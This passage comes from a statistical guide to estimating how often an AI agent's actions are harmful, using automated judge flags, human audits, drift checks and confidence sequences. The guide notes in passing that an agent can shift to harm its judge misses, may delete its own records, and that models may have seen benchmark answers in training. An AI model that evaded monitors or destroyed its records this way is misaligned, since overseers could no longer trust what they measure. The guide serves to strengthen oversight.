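With fewer than about 25 labels, the approximations become less reliable. Chen, Guo and Li tested one setting with 20 labels, an outcome rate of 30% and a judge that was right 95% of the time, and their formula overstated the chance of detecting a difference by about 10%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. With small samples, it also moves the estimated weight toward a more stable value and accounts for uncertainty about the weight when computing the interval. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer a permutation test that doesn't need a normal approximation, but it requires the human and automatic score differences to be distributed symmetrically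 around their averages.

None of these minimums is safe for rare harm. A random audit of 15 actions from the invented log would find no harm 86% of the time. In about a quarter of 100-action audits, the judge and the reviewers would agree on every action. The difference estimator's estimated correction and standard error would then both be zero, and the team would report the raw flag rate of 2%, twice the true rate, as if it were exact. The regression estimator would report exactly 0% in the 37% of 100-action audits that found no harm.

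With 1,000 random reviews, the usual 95% interval for the regression estimator contains the true rate about 94% of the time, but its limits can still be too low. For the audit with 28 flagged actions, the interval is 0.41% to 1.56%. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the scale of log(r/(1 − r)) and then convert them back, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. For the same audit, this method gives an interval of 0.55% to 1.76%, which extends farther above the estimate than below it.

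### Auditing where the model used to be wrong

Predictions reduce the variance of the estimate most when reviewers concentrate on actions where the model's predictions are likely to be far off. The model's past errors are the natural guide to these actions, but the pattern of errors can change without any visible sign.

Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged actions in the invented log use a database tool on which the judge has never made a mistake. The team reviews only 10 of them, along with 190 flagged actions and 800 other unflagged ones. If the judge still makes no mistakes on that tool, the standard error is 0.16 points, about half that of a simple random audit of the same size.

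A software update then makes 2% of the database actions harmful, and the judge flags none of them. The true rate rises to 1.196%. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 0.47 points, compared with 0.34 for the random audit. In 82% of the guided audits, none of the 10 database actions is found harmful, so the estimated standard errors don't reflect the change. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate in about 70% of guided audits, down from about 86% before the update, compared with about 94% of random audits.

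Combining separate Wilson intervals for the three groups would show how little the team knows about the database actions. Finding no harm in ten reviewed actions is consistent with a harm rate of up to 28% in that group, so the upper limit for the whole log would be close to 4%. To narrow the interval without assuming that the old pattern still holds, the team has to review more database actions. If it drew 300 of its 1,000 reviews at random from the whole log and divided the rest as before, it would review about 37 database actions and find at least one of the new harmful ones in about half of all audits instead of 18%.

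## Reviewer mistakes, repeated looks and drift

The estimators so far assume that every reviewer's verdict is correct, that the team calculates its interval once, at a sample size it chose in advance, and that the agent and the judge stay the same in the meantime. If any of these assumptions fails, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the weights and predictions are right.

### How reviewer errors affect a rare harm rate

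Suppose reviewers miss a share m of harmful actions and wrongly label a share g of harmless ones harmful. By the same formula as for the judge's flag rate, the audit then measures, on average,

measured rate = (1 − m) × R + g × (1 − R)

Reviewers who miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flag one harmless action in 200 would be good by most standards, but they would measure a harm rate of 1.39% in the invented log instead of 0.996%. Their misses lower the measured rate by 0.10 percentage points, and their false alarms raise it by 0.50.

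Nearly all of the increase comes from unflagged actions. In an audit of 200 flagged and 800 unflagged actions, these reviewers would wrongly label about four unflagged actions harmful and find only one or two that are harmful. Each of those verdicts adds 0.12 percentage points to the estimate. Reviewing more actions narrows the interval but leaves it centered around 1.39%.

The two kinds of error can also cancel. This happens when the true rate is g/(g + m), or 4.8% for these reviewers, according to a formula that Dobi and colleagues give for automated labelers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that a language model called Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets hateful, which was the true share, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labeled 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, it would label about 24% of tweets hateful in a set where only 1% are. A team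 therefore has to check individual labels, because the total can be correct even when many labels are wrong.

### An experiment on labeling rare cases

Reviewers' error rates can depend on how often they see a positive case. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* by having people classify images of white blood cells as cancerous "blast" cells or normal ones.

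They first reanalyzed two laboratory experiments with 96 students. The experimenters told the students what share of the images in each block were blasts, from 10% to 90%, and gave no feedback during the main task. In blocks with more blasts, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. When 10% of the images were blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts on average.

Combining several students' answers reduced errors in most conditions. But when blasts made up 10% of the images, larger groups missed more of them, because the typical student missed more than half of the blasts.

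For the field experiment, the researchers recruited 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback only on those. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback.

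When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of normal cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, even though the images they were labeling for real contained the same share of blasts in both cases. Groups of nine who gave yes-or-no answers after the 20% feedback still missed 28% of blasts.

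The lowest miss rate under 20% feedback came from adjusting the groups' average probabilities. These averages were too low: among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were really blasts. Using the images with known answers, the researchers fitted the correction

new log odds = α × old log odds + β

where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). This reduced the groups' misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Adjusting only each person's own answers backfired, raising the individual miss rate to 58%.

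A false alarm rate of 3% may be acceptable when 20% of images are positive. With the same error rates, an audit of the invented log would measure a harm rate of 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. Epping and colleagues recommend balanced feedback mainly where misses have serious consequences. A team estimating the rate of a rare event should be more cautious about using it.

It is hard to predict how the rarity of errors will affect people who review an agent's actions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can make people less or more willing to call something positive, depending partly on feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who received feedback became more reluctant to call a lesion positive when positives were rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared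 or slightly reversed.

Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also missed rare fake IDs, and its data don't support feedback as a remedy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a more promising approach from visual search. Short blocks with feedback and many targets made people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare.

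The way a team divides its reviews between flagged and unflagged actions also changes how often reviewers see harmful ones. In the invented log, about 1% of the actions in a simple random audit are harmful, compared with 8% in the 200/800 audit and 20% in an equal split. If the team changes the split from one month to the next, its reviewers' error rates may change too. Mixing flagged and unflagged actions in one queue, without showing the flags, at least prevents reviewers from treating the two groups differently.

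### Second reviews, known cases and expert decisions

The table below compares remedies for the reviewers who miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. It assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that the expert is always right.

| Procedure for the 200/800 audit | Measured rate | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One review per action | 1.39% | 0 |
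| Count a positive only if a second reviewer agrees | 0.81% | about 78 |
| An expert decides every positive | 0.90% | about 78 |
| Two reviews per action, and a third if they disagree | 0.98% | about 1,020 |

A second review of positives takes little effort and removes nearly all the false alarms. But the second reviewer can also dismiss real harm that the first reviewer caught, so the measured rate goes from too high to too low. Having an expert decide the positives avoids this additional loss, but the expert never sees the harm that the first reviewer missed.

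These remedies work less well if reviewers tend to misread the same actions. Experts at Pinterest who examine automated false alarms typically find borderline content, which other reviewers may well misjudge in the same way. If half of the false alarms in the example came from actions that every reviewer misreads, a second review would still leave about 0.25 percentage points of error.

Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with a majority vote of three on content that experts had already labeled. The majority caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations in one policy area and 2.8 points more in another. Its false positive rate was lower by 1.9 and 1.3 points, respectively, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high in each area. In a random audit of the invented log, a false positive rate of 1.9% would nearly triple the measured harm rate. The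 rate on ordinary content could be lower if the expert-labeled set contained more borderline cases.

A better way to measure misses is to add cases with known answers to the queue. If reviewers miss 5 of 50 known harmful actions, the Wilson interval for their miss rate is 4% to 21%. After an expert has removed the false alarms, the team can divide the measured 0.90% by the share of harm that reviewers catch, which gives a harm rate between 0.94% and 1.14%. That range includes only the uncertainty about misses. The known cases must be about as hard to recognize as the harm in the log, or the correction will be wrong.

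It takes many known cases to show that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to label 3,000 known harmless actions without a mistake to show that their false positive rate is below 0.1%. Reviewing positives a second time is more efficient because false alarms can occur only among positive verdicts.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image datasets, one volunteer reviewer flagged none of 15 correctly labeled images but accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels. With so few images, the reviewer's true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 55%, and the false positive rate could be almost 20%. When the researchers used these results to adjust their automated judges' error rates, the correction for one group of images attributed all of the judges' apparent false alarms to wrong labels the reviewer had missed.

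### When a selected action never gets a verdict

Even a few missing verdicts can bias a random audit. Suppose reviewers finish 98% of harmless actions but only 70% of harmful ones, because harmful ones have longer and more confusing logs. In the 200/800 audit, only about 43 of the 1,000 verdicts would be missing, but the harm rate estimated from the completed reviews alone would average 0.79%, a fifth below the true rate. Replacing unfinished actions with easier ones would restore the sample size but would not remove the bias.

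A missing verdict creates more uncertainty about the harm rate when the action has a larger weight. If 40 unflagged actions have no verdict and reviewers find two harmful ones among the other 760, the harm rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 5.9%, before allowing for sampling error. If the 40 actions without a verdict are flagged ones, the range is only 0.4 percentage points wide. Reviewers with limited time should therefore finish the unflagged actions first.

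*Hard or Mislabeled?* reports the same kind of range for unclear answers. The team can narrow its range if it can justify a limit on the share of unlabeled actions that are harmful. If at most 10% of the 40 unlabeled actions could be harmful, the upper end falls from 5.9% to 1.5%.

The team can also draw a random sample of the unfinished actions and review those until each has a verdict. If it chose 10 of the 40, each would represent four unfinished actions. The team would not have to assume that finished and unfinished actions are alike, but ten reviews give little precision. Even if all ten were harmless, as many as nine of the 40 could plausibly be harmful, which would add 1.1 points to the estimated rate.

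### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose the reviewers make no mistakes, but the team recalculates the harm rate after every 100 reviews and stops as soon as the 95% interval falls below its safety limit. Each interval may have 95% coverage at its own sample size, but the team gets several chances to stop on one that is too low. It is also more likely to stop when reviewers happen to have found unusually little harm.

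For normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes the truth is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If the team never stopped looking, it would eventually get such an interval.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audit streams and recalculated the intervals after every episode up to 3,000. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate at every recalculation in only 53.5% of streams. Confidence sequences, which allow for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, but they were wider on average at the end of the stream.

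If the team knows how many times it will look, it can take the simpler approach of widening every interval in advance. For four planned looks, it can use 98.75% intervals, which are about 27% wider than 95% intervals under the normal approximation. The chance that at least one of the four misses the true value is then at most 5%.

Monthly audits of separate logs are a different case, because each interval estimates the rate for its own month. A 95% interval is still appropriate for each month. But over a year of independent audits, there is a 46% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate for its month, so a single surprising month is weak evidence of change.

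### How a confidence sequence works

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true rate with a chosen probability. One can be built by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 for each candidate harm rate and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes every candidate against which the gambler has reached $20.

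Suppose reviewers check randomly drawn actions and the candidate rate is 5%. A gambler who thinks harm is rarer could choose a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.025 after each harmless action and by 0.525 after each harmful one. This is fair at a rate of 5%, because

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

After 122 harmless actions in a row, the gambler's wealth passes $20 and the team can rule out 5%. Each harmful action increases the number of harmless ones needed by about 26. With a fixed sample size, the rule of three needs only 59 harmless actions, and no harmful ones, to rule out the same rate. The gambler could also reach $20 after 59 harmless actions by betting everything each time, but would lose it all at the first harmful action. The additional reviews let the team continue after finding harm and stop at any time.

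Ameur and colleagues combine this idea with the difference estimator. Their update for each action is

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (p_i + A_i (y_i − p_i)/π_i − R)]

where R is the candidate rate and λ the size and direction of the bet. They average the wealth from bets in both directions to get an upper and a lower limit. The predictions p_i and audit probabilities π_i can use everything learned from earlier actions, but not the current action's label. Bets also have to be smaller than the lowest audit probability, because dividing an error by a small probability could otherwise make the wealth negative.

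This guarantee requires the expected harm rate to stay constant. It applies to an unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. It does not apply if the agent is updated, the tasks are related, or the tasks are sampled without replacement from a small fixed set.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a version for an existing list of transactions. An auditor estimates what share of a company's money is misstated, and can stop once the interval is narrow enough. As reviews come in, the method subtracts the known misstatements from each candidate total, so the bets concern only the remainder. The auditor can also use an AI system's scores to choose the next transaction. If the scores are uninformative, the method gradually stops using them to calculate the interval.

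Shekhar and colleagues also point out that to know the misstated share to within half a percentage point with no chance of error, the auditor would have to examine transactions from the largest down until less than 0.5% of the money remained unexamined. In the invented log, where every action counts equally, that would take about 99,500 reviews.

Election auditors use the same principle to decide when they have checked enough ballots. *RiLACS* (2021) shows that auditors can certify a result as soon as the whole interval supports it, and can keep counting afterward without increasing the risk of error. A team could similarly approve an agent once the current interval in the confidence sequence is entirely below the safety limit.

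### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If an automated judge starts giving worse scores, either the agent or the judge may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. Because the anchors never change, a change in their average score beyond random variation must come from the judge.

Li runs two monitors, both based on the betting method. The score monitor checks for falling scores on new outputs, and the anchor monitor checks for any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors. If only the score monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the score monitor, the verdict is that the judge has changed. This waiting period is necessary because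 a harsher judge also lowers the scores on new outputs, and the score monitor may react sooner.

The experiments used assistant responses and text summaries that people had already rated. Each stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. Li tested two real changes to the judge, one to a newer, more lenient model and the other to a stricter scoring prompt.

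| Outcome | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model correctly detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the system, waiting 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the system, waiting 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| False alarms on anchors without any change, betting method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on anchors without any change, repeated ordinary test | 75% | 67% |

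The monitor did not attribute the new model's effect on scores to the system in any run, partly because lenient scores can't trigger a monitor that only looks for declines. The stricter prompt is the harder test. The system had also become worse in half of the 120 runs with that prompt, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too. A team that gets this verdict therefore still has to check whether the system has declined.

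Using too few anchors can make the method misleading. In tests on assistant responses with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 runs when it used 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 items. With 200 anchors and one anchor score per five items, it never did. The new model triggered an alarm a median of about 500 items after the switch. Li adds that the anchors' labels go out of date if the standard changes, and that pooling all topics makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect.

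Human labels aren't strictly necessary for detecting a change in the judge, because they are the same before and after and so cancel out of the average change in the gap. They do reduce the noise from scoring only one random anchor at a time, and they show whether the new judge agrees better or worse with people. If the judge is cheap to run, a team can keep 10,000 old actions and have every new version score all of them. If the false positive rate in the invented log rose from 1.21% to 1.6%, the judge would flag about 39 more of the 10,000. With only 200 old actions, it would flag about one more.

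Old actions can't show how the judge handles new behavior, such as the unrecognized harm after the software update described earlier. The team still needs random human reviews of recent actions to find that out.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check of this kind. The team samples about 300 recent explanations for human review, using the same strata each time and adding extra items from newer parts of the catalog. At least three people rate them, and the team checks whether the judge falls outside the range of the human raters. It never did during a large online test.

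### Checks for each period

Most of these checks use reviews that the team already needs for its estimate:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score a fixed set of old actions again | The flag rate on the set changes | The judge has changed |
| Compare the new log's flag rate with the last one | It changes, but the rate on old actions doesn't | The agent or its tasks have changed |
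| Review a random sample of unflagged actions | More harm, with a steady flag rate | The judge is missing a new kind of harm |
| Give reviewers some known cases | More mistakes than before | Reviewers or their instructions have changed |
| Review positives a second time | Fewer are confirmed | Reviewers are raising more false alarms |
| Count selected actions without a verdict | More are missing, or most are in one stratum | The finished reviews may no longer represent the log |

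At Pinterest, labeling decisions and changes in the mix of topics often explain more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Dobi and colleagues therefore record which version of the policy, prompt and model produced each label, and use fixed model versions where possible. In one policy area, models differed by up to 18 percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so changing the model could look like a change in the content. When the definition or the labeler changes, the team can relabel earlier samples to keep the series comparable.

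Suppose that in October the judge flags 2,400 actions in the invented log instead of 2,000. If it also flags 20% more of the old actions when rerun on them, the judge has changed, and the team should have one version score both months before comparing them. If the old actions get the same flags as before, the team should look at the human verdicts on the new ones. If 40% of flagged actions are still harmful, the number of harmful flagged actions has risen from 800 to 960. If only 33% are harmful, the number is still 800 and all the extra flags are false alarms. With 200 reviews of flagged actions a month, the team can't reliably tell 40% from 33%. It would need about 800 a month for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

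## Deciding whether imputation error is acceptable

A team can decide whether the bias from imputation is acceptable by comparing it with the variance of a full audit, the width of the reported interval, or the margin between the estimate and a decision limit. The same predictions can be acceptable by one of these comparisons but not by another.

### Bias against variance

Suppose the team again reviews only 200 flagged actions and assumes, from last month's audit, that 0.2% of unflagged actions are harmful. The alternative is to review 800 unflagged actions as well. Imputation has the smaller mean squared error if

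bias² + variance of the imputed estimate < variance of the audited estimate

Both options estimate the flagged part in the same way, so only the unflagged part makes a difference.

| True harm rate among unflagged actions | Root mean squared error if imputed (points) | Root mean squared error if audited (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.4% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.6% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
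| 1.0% | 0.79 | 0.35 |

Imputation gives a better estimate than sampling if the true unflagged rate is between about 0.09% and 0.43%. Even if harm among unflagged actions has doubled since last month, the old figure is slightly more accurate and saves 800 reviews.

But the team doesn't know which row of the table applies, and the audit it wants to avoid would barely help it find out. At the upper break-even point, the bias equals one standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and a 5% significance test detects a bias of that size only about one time in six. When reviewers find 2 harmful actions among 800 unflagged ones, the Wilson interval of 0.07% to 0.91% includes both rates at which imputation is the more accurate method and rates at which it isn't.

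Past audits can help. If the model's predictions matched the reviewers' findings over 12 monthly audits of this size, the standard error of the average difference would be only about 0.04 points. That would be good evidence about the model's usual bias, but it wouldn't apply to a month in which a software update changed the agent.

### How much bias an interval can absorb

Let b be the bias divided by the standard error, and Φ(x) the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval is then

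coverage = Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

| Bias, in standard errors | Coverage | Chance that the whole interval is too low, if the estimate is biased downward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 7% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 48% | 52% |

A bias of half a standard error lowers the interval's coverage by only three percentage points, which may be tolerable for a routine report. It is more serious for a safety claim, because the bias puts nearly all the misses on one side. If the model underestimates harm by half a standard error, the interval's upper limit falls below the true rate almost three times as often as it should.

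A bias that is small today can become large relative to the standard error as the log grows, because additional unreviewed actions shrink the standard error but leave the bias unchanged. Suppose the team wants to estimate the rate of harmful actions in the process that generates the log, and treats both of last month's rates as exact. If 0.21% of unflagged actions are harmful instead of 0.20%, the bias is about 0.01 percentage points. Coverage is still 91% with 100,000 actions, but it falls to 58% with a million and is close to zero with ten million.

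If the team can defend a limit on the size of the bias, it can extend the interval by that limit in both directions. The wider interval has at least 95% coverage as long as the true bias stays within the limit.

### How wrong the predictions must be to change the decision

Suppose the team will keep the agent running only if its harm rate is below 1.5%. Harmful flagged actions account for 0.8 points. To reach the limit, the harm rate among unflagged actions would have to be

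(1.5% − 0.8%) / 0.98 = 0.71%

This is 3.6 times the assumed 0.2%. The judge would have missed 700 harmful actions instead of 196, and its sensitivity would be 53% instead of 80%.

The team therefore only needs to rule out an unflagged rate of 0.71%, which doesn't require a precise estimate. If that were the rate, 500 random unflagged reviews would find no harm about 3% of the time, and 300 would find none about 12% of the time. Excluding it at 95% confidence takes at least 418 reviews with no harm found, so 500 would be enough and 300 would not.

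These figures treat the flagged part as known. If it were 0.94%, the upper end of its Wilson interval in the 200/800 audit, the unflagged rate would only have to reach 0.57%, and the team would need about 520 reviews that find no errors.

Feng and colleagues set up such decisions as a test that starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the limit. The test can then go wrong by approving an unsafe system or by rejecting a safe one. A plan that tolerates no harmful findings often makes the second mistake:

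| Harmful unflagged actions allowed | Random unflagged reviews needed | Chance that the agent in the invented log passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 420 | 43% |
| 1 | about 660 | 62% |
| 2 | about 880 | 74% |
| 3 | about 1,080 | 83% |
| 4 | about 1,280 | 88% |

Every plan has a 5% chance of approving an agent whose unflagged rate is 0.71%. The team has to choose a plan before it starts, because adding reviews after a bad result gives the agent another chance to pass. The audit that found 2 harmful actions in 800 narrowly fails this standard, because at a rate of 0.71% reviewers would find two or fewer about 8% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed.

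The same imputed rate can be good enough for one decision and not for another. With a limit of 3%, about 130 clean reviews would be enough. With a limit of 1%, the team would need almost 1,500, and this agent would pass only about 5% of the time because its true rate is so close to the limit.

### Bounds for actions that nobody can review

Some actions leave no usable record, so more reviews cannot show whether they were harmful. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists had a similar problem with people who had not been tested. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated the range of infection rates consistent with the test data and a few assumptions that seemed credible. They concluded that infection might be substantially more common than reported.

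The calculation for an audit is the same as for missing verdicts. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions left no readable record, and 1% of the rest are harmful. The overall rate is then between 0.98%, if none of the 2,000 was harmful, and 2.98%, if all of them were. The range is as wide as the unreviewable share of the log, and reviewing more of the other actions doesn't narrow it.

To narrow it, the team has to assume something about how the two groups differ. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, limits the odds ratio between being infected and getting tested. For an audit, let o be the odds of harm among reviewable actions, which is the harm rate divided by one minus the harm rate, and let k be the factor by which the odds are higher among unreviewable ones. Then

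harm rate among unreviewable actions = k × o / (1 + k × o)

| Odds of harm among unreviewable actions | Their harm rate | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rest | 1% | 1.00% |
| 2 times as high | 2% | 1.02% |
| 10 times as high | 9% | 1.16% |
| 35 times as high | 26% | 1.50% |
| No limit | up to 100% | up to 2.98% |

This sensitivity analysis shows that the odds would have to be about 35 times as high to reach the 1.5% limit, but it doesn't establish the right value of k. The team can then judge whether a 35-fold increase is plausible. It could be if the agent may have deleted the missing records, but not if a random storage fault caused the loss.

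Even the direction of the difference depends on how cases enter the data. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms, so Stoye assumed that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested ones, which makes the rate among tested people an upper limit on the overall rate. *How many people are infected?* (2020) found some indication of the opposite in Austria's mass testing, where participants seemed less likely to be infected, which would make their rate a lower limit. Actions reviewed because of user complaints probably have a higher error rate than the rest, while actions reviewed only because their records are complete may have a lower one.

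A directional assumption can also be too weak to help. If a team has reviewed only flagged actions, found 40% of them harmful, and assumes that unflagged ones are no worse, it can conclude only that the overall harm rate is at most 40%.

The choice of which quantity to limit also matters. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye objects that this largely fixes the answer in advance, because at least a tenth of people with negative tests must then be infected, whatever the data. When 10% of tests were positive, the assumption implied that the test detected only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. He prefers to limit the test's sensitivity, on which there is medical research.

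If we assume that an automated judge catches at least half of all harm, the rate in the invented log is between 0.8% and 1.6%. But if reviewers confirmed none of the judge's flags, the same assumption would imply that the judge had missed nothing, which is wrong for a kind of harm that the judge can't recognize.

When several quantities are uncertain, their worst values may not be able to occur together. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that ignoring how a test's possible sensitivity and specificity depend on each other makes the range for the infection rate wider than necessary. Suppose reviewers label 100 calibration actions harmful, of which the judge flags 80, and 900 harmless, of which it flags 20. If up to 10 of those 20 flagged actions are really harmful, correcting their labels raises the judge's sensitivity and lowers its false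 positive rate at the same time. For a log with a flag rate of 4%, the corrected harm rate is then between 2.29% and 3.56%. Letting sensitivity and the false positive rate vary independently would widen that range to between 2.23% and 3.65%.

### When harm tends to escape the judge

Imputing from the judge's scores assumes that harm is equally common among reviewed and unreviewed actions with the same score. The assumption fails if whatever makes an action harmful also makes it hard to recognize as harmful. For example, an action may look routine in the log but be harmful because of something the log doesn't contain.

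Using the judge to prevent harm makes the problem worse. If the team blocks every flagged action in the invented log, no confirmed flags remain among the actions that go ahead, but 196 of those 98,000 actions are still harmful. A model trained only on confirmed flags would predict almost no remaining harm. Similarly, if developers change an agent until the judge flags fewer actions, they can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the agent is doing less harm or has shifted to forms of harm that the judge misses.

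Missed harm may also be more serious than detected harm. If each of the 196 missed actions did five times as much damage as each of the 800 flagged ones, the missed actions would account for 20% of harmful actions but 55% of the damage.

Random reviews of unflagged actions measure this harm if reviewers can recognize it. Reviewers who read the same log as the judge may miss the same cases, so they should also see evidence the judge didn't have, such as what the action changed or what happened to the user afterward. Keeping measurement separate from enforcement also helps. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues label sampled items with a model independent of those used for enforcement, so changes in enforcement affect the measured rate less.

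### Ranking, trends, comparisons and ceilings

How accurate imputation must be depends on its use. If the predictions are used only to choose which actions to review first, only their order matters, so a model that doubles every probability of harm produces the same queue as a correct one. If the order is poor, reviewers find less harm per hour, but a weighted estimate from a random audit remains valid.

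A constant bias is usually acceptable for following a trend, but a changing one isn't. A raw flag rate also understates relative changes. In the earlier example, harm doubled but the flag rate rose by only about 40%.

Dobi and colleagues compare one week's average with another's to decide whether a change is real. If h is the half-width of a daily 95% interval, and daily errors are independent, the smallest change they can detect 80% of the time is

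minimum detectable change ≈ 0.76 × h

With a daily estimate of 1% plus or minus 0.2 points, the minimum detectable change is about 0.15 points. In three policy areas, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day and can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because errors on neighboring days are often correlated. If the correlation were 0.5 between consecutive days and halved with each further day of separation, the variance of a weekly average would be 2.4 times as large and the minimum detectable change would be 56% larger.

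Comparing two systems requires their biases to be nearly equal. Ameur and colleagues show that a corrected judge ranks two agents in the wrong order exactly when the difference between their biases favors the worse agent by more than the true gap between them. If bias could shift each agent's estimate by up to 0.2 points in either direction, an estimated gap of less than 0.4 points doesn't establish which agent is safer, however many actions the judge has scored.

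When each system's rate is known only within a range, Ameur and colleagues rank one system above another only if their ranges don't overlap. In 1,000 simulations with biased interval centers, the sets of possible ranks always contained every system's true rank. Ranking by the midpoints gave every system its true rank in only 3.7% of simulations. Treating related tasks as independent can also make equally good systems appear to differ. In a simulation with eight equally good systems and ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories, it produced a false difference 18.8% of the time. Accounting for the shared repositories reduced this to 3.5%.

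Certifying that harm is below a ceiling is the most demanding use, because a constant bias doesn't cancel and an underestimate can lead to approval of an unsafe system. The team needs either random reviews of unflagged actions or a defensible upper limit on missed harm.

### When Pinterest corrects its measured rate

Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the labeler's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when its bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. At the first threshold, about one in ten measured violations is a false positive. The measured rate is then about 11% too high if the labeler catches every violation, but roughly correct if it misses 10% of them, because the two errors nearly cancel. A constant error of this size wouldn't distort a trend much. The second condition addresses the risk that the labeler's errors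 drift over time, which could look like a change in the content in a policy area where the team wants to detect a 5% change.

Always applying the correction would add noise. If the false positive rate is f and the team estimates it from n harmless items, the correction removes a bias of about f but adds a variance of about f/n. Ignoring missed violations, it reduces the mean squared error only if f² > f/n, which means n > 1/f. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the team needs more than 1,000 harmless items. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their validation samples around the number of harmless items.

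Those items should come from the same random sample as the measurement. Suppose 5% of posts receive half of all views, and the labeler wrongly flags 1% of these popular posts but only 0.1% of the others. The false positive rate is 0.145% per post but 0.55% per view. If the measured rate is 2% of views, the per-post error would look too small to need correction, but the relevant per-view error is more than a quarter of the measured rate. If Pinterest confirms such a bias, it updates the error rates, applies the correction and revises the figures for the affected days.

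### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. The company chose them because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82) had flawed tests or descriptions.

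The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the audited problems. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so the rate for the full set of 500 is at least 16.4%. If all 362 unaudited problems were flawed too, it would be 88.8%. Applying 59.4% to the full set assumes that problems o3 solved consistently are flawed as often as those it didn't. This is unlikely, because tests that reject correct solutions make problems harder to solve. If the odds of a flaw were a tenth as high among the unaudited problems as among the audited ones, the overall rate would be about 26%.

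We also cannot assume that the unaudited problems are sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, and OpenAI suspects that models saw some of the solutions in training. Solved problems can therefore be flawed. An audit that selects problems by failure is also likely to miss tests that accept incomplete solutions, because such tests make a problem easier to pass.

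Reviewing a random 60 of the remaining 362 problems would narrow the range considerably. If engineers found six flawed ones, the Wilson interval would put the rate for the full set between 20% and 31%.

The lower limit may be enough, however, to support OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores, whatever the upper limit is. The best published score had reached 80.9%. If 16.4% of problems reject correct solutions, a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%, so the remaining differences between leading models would be weak evidence about their ability.

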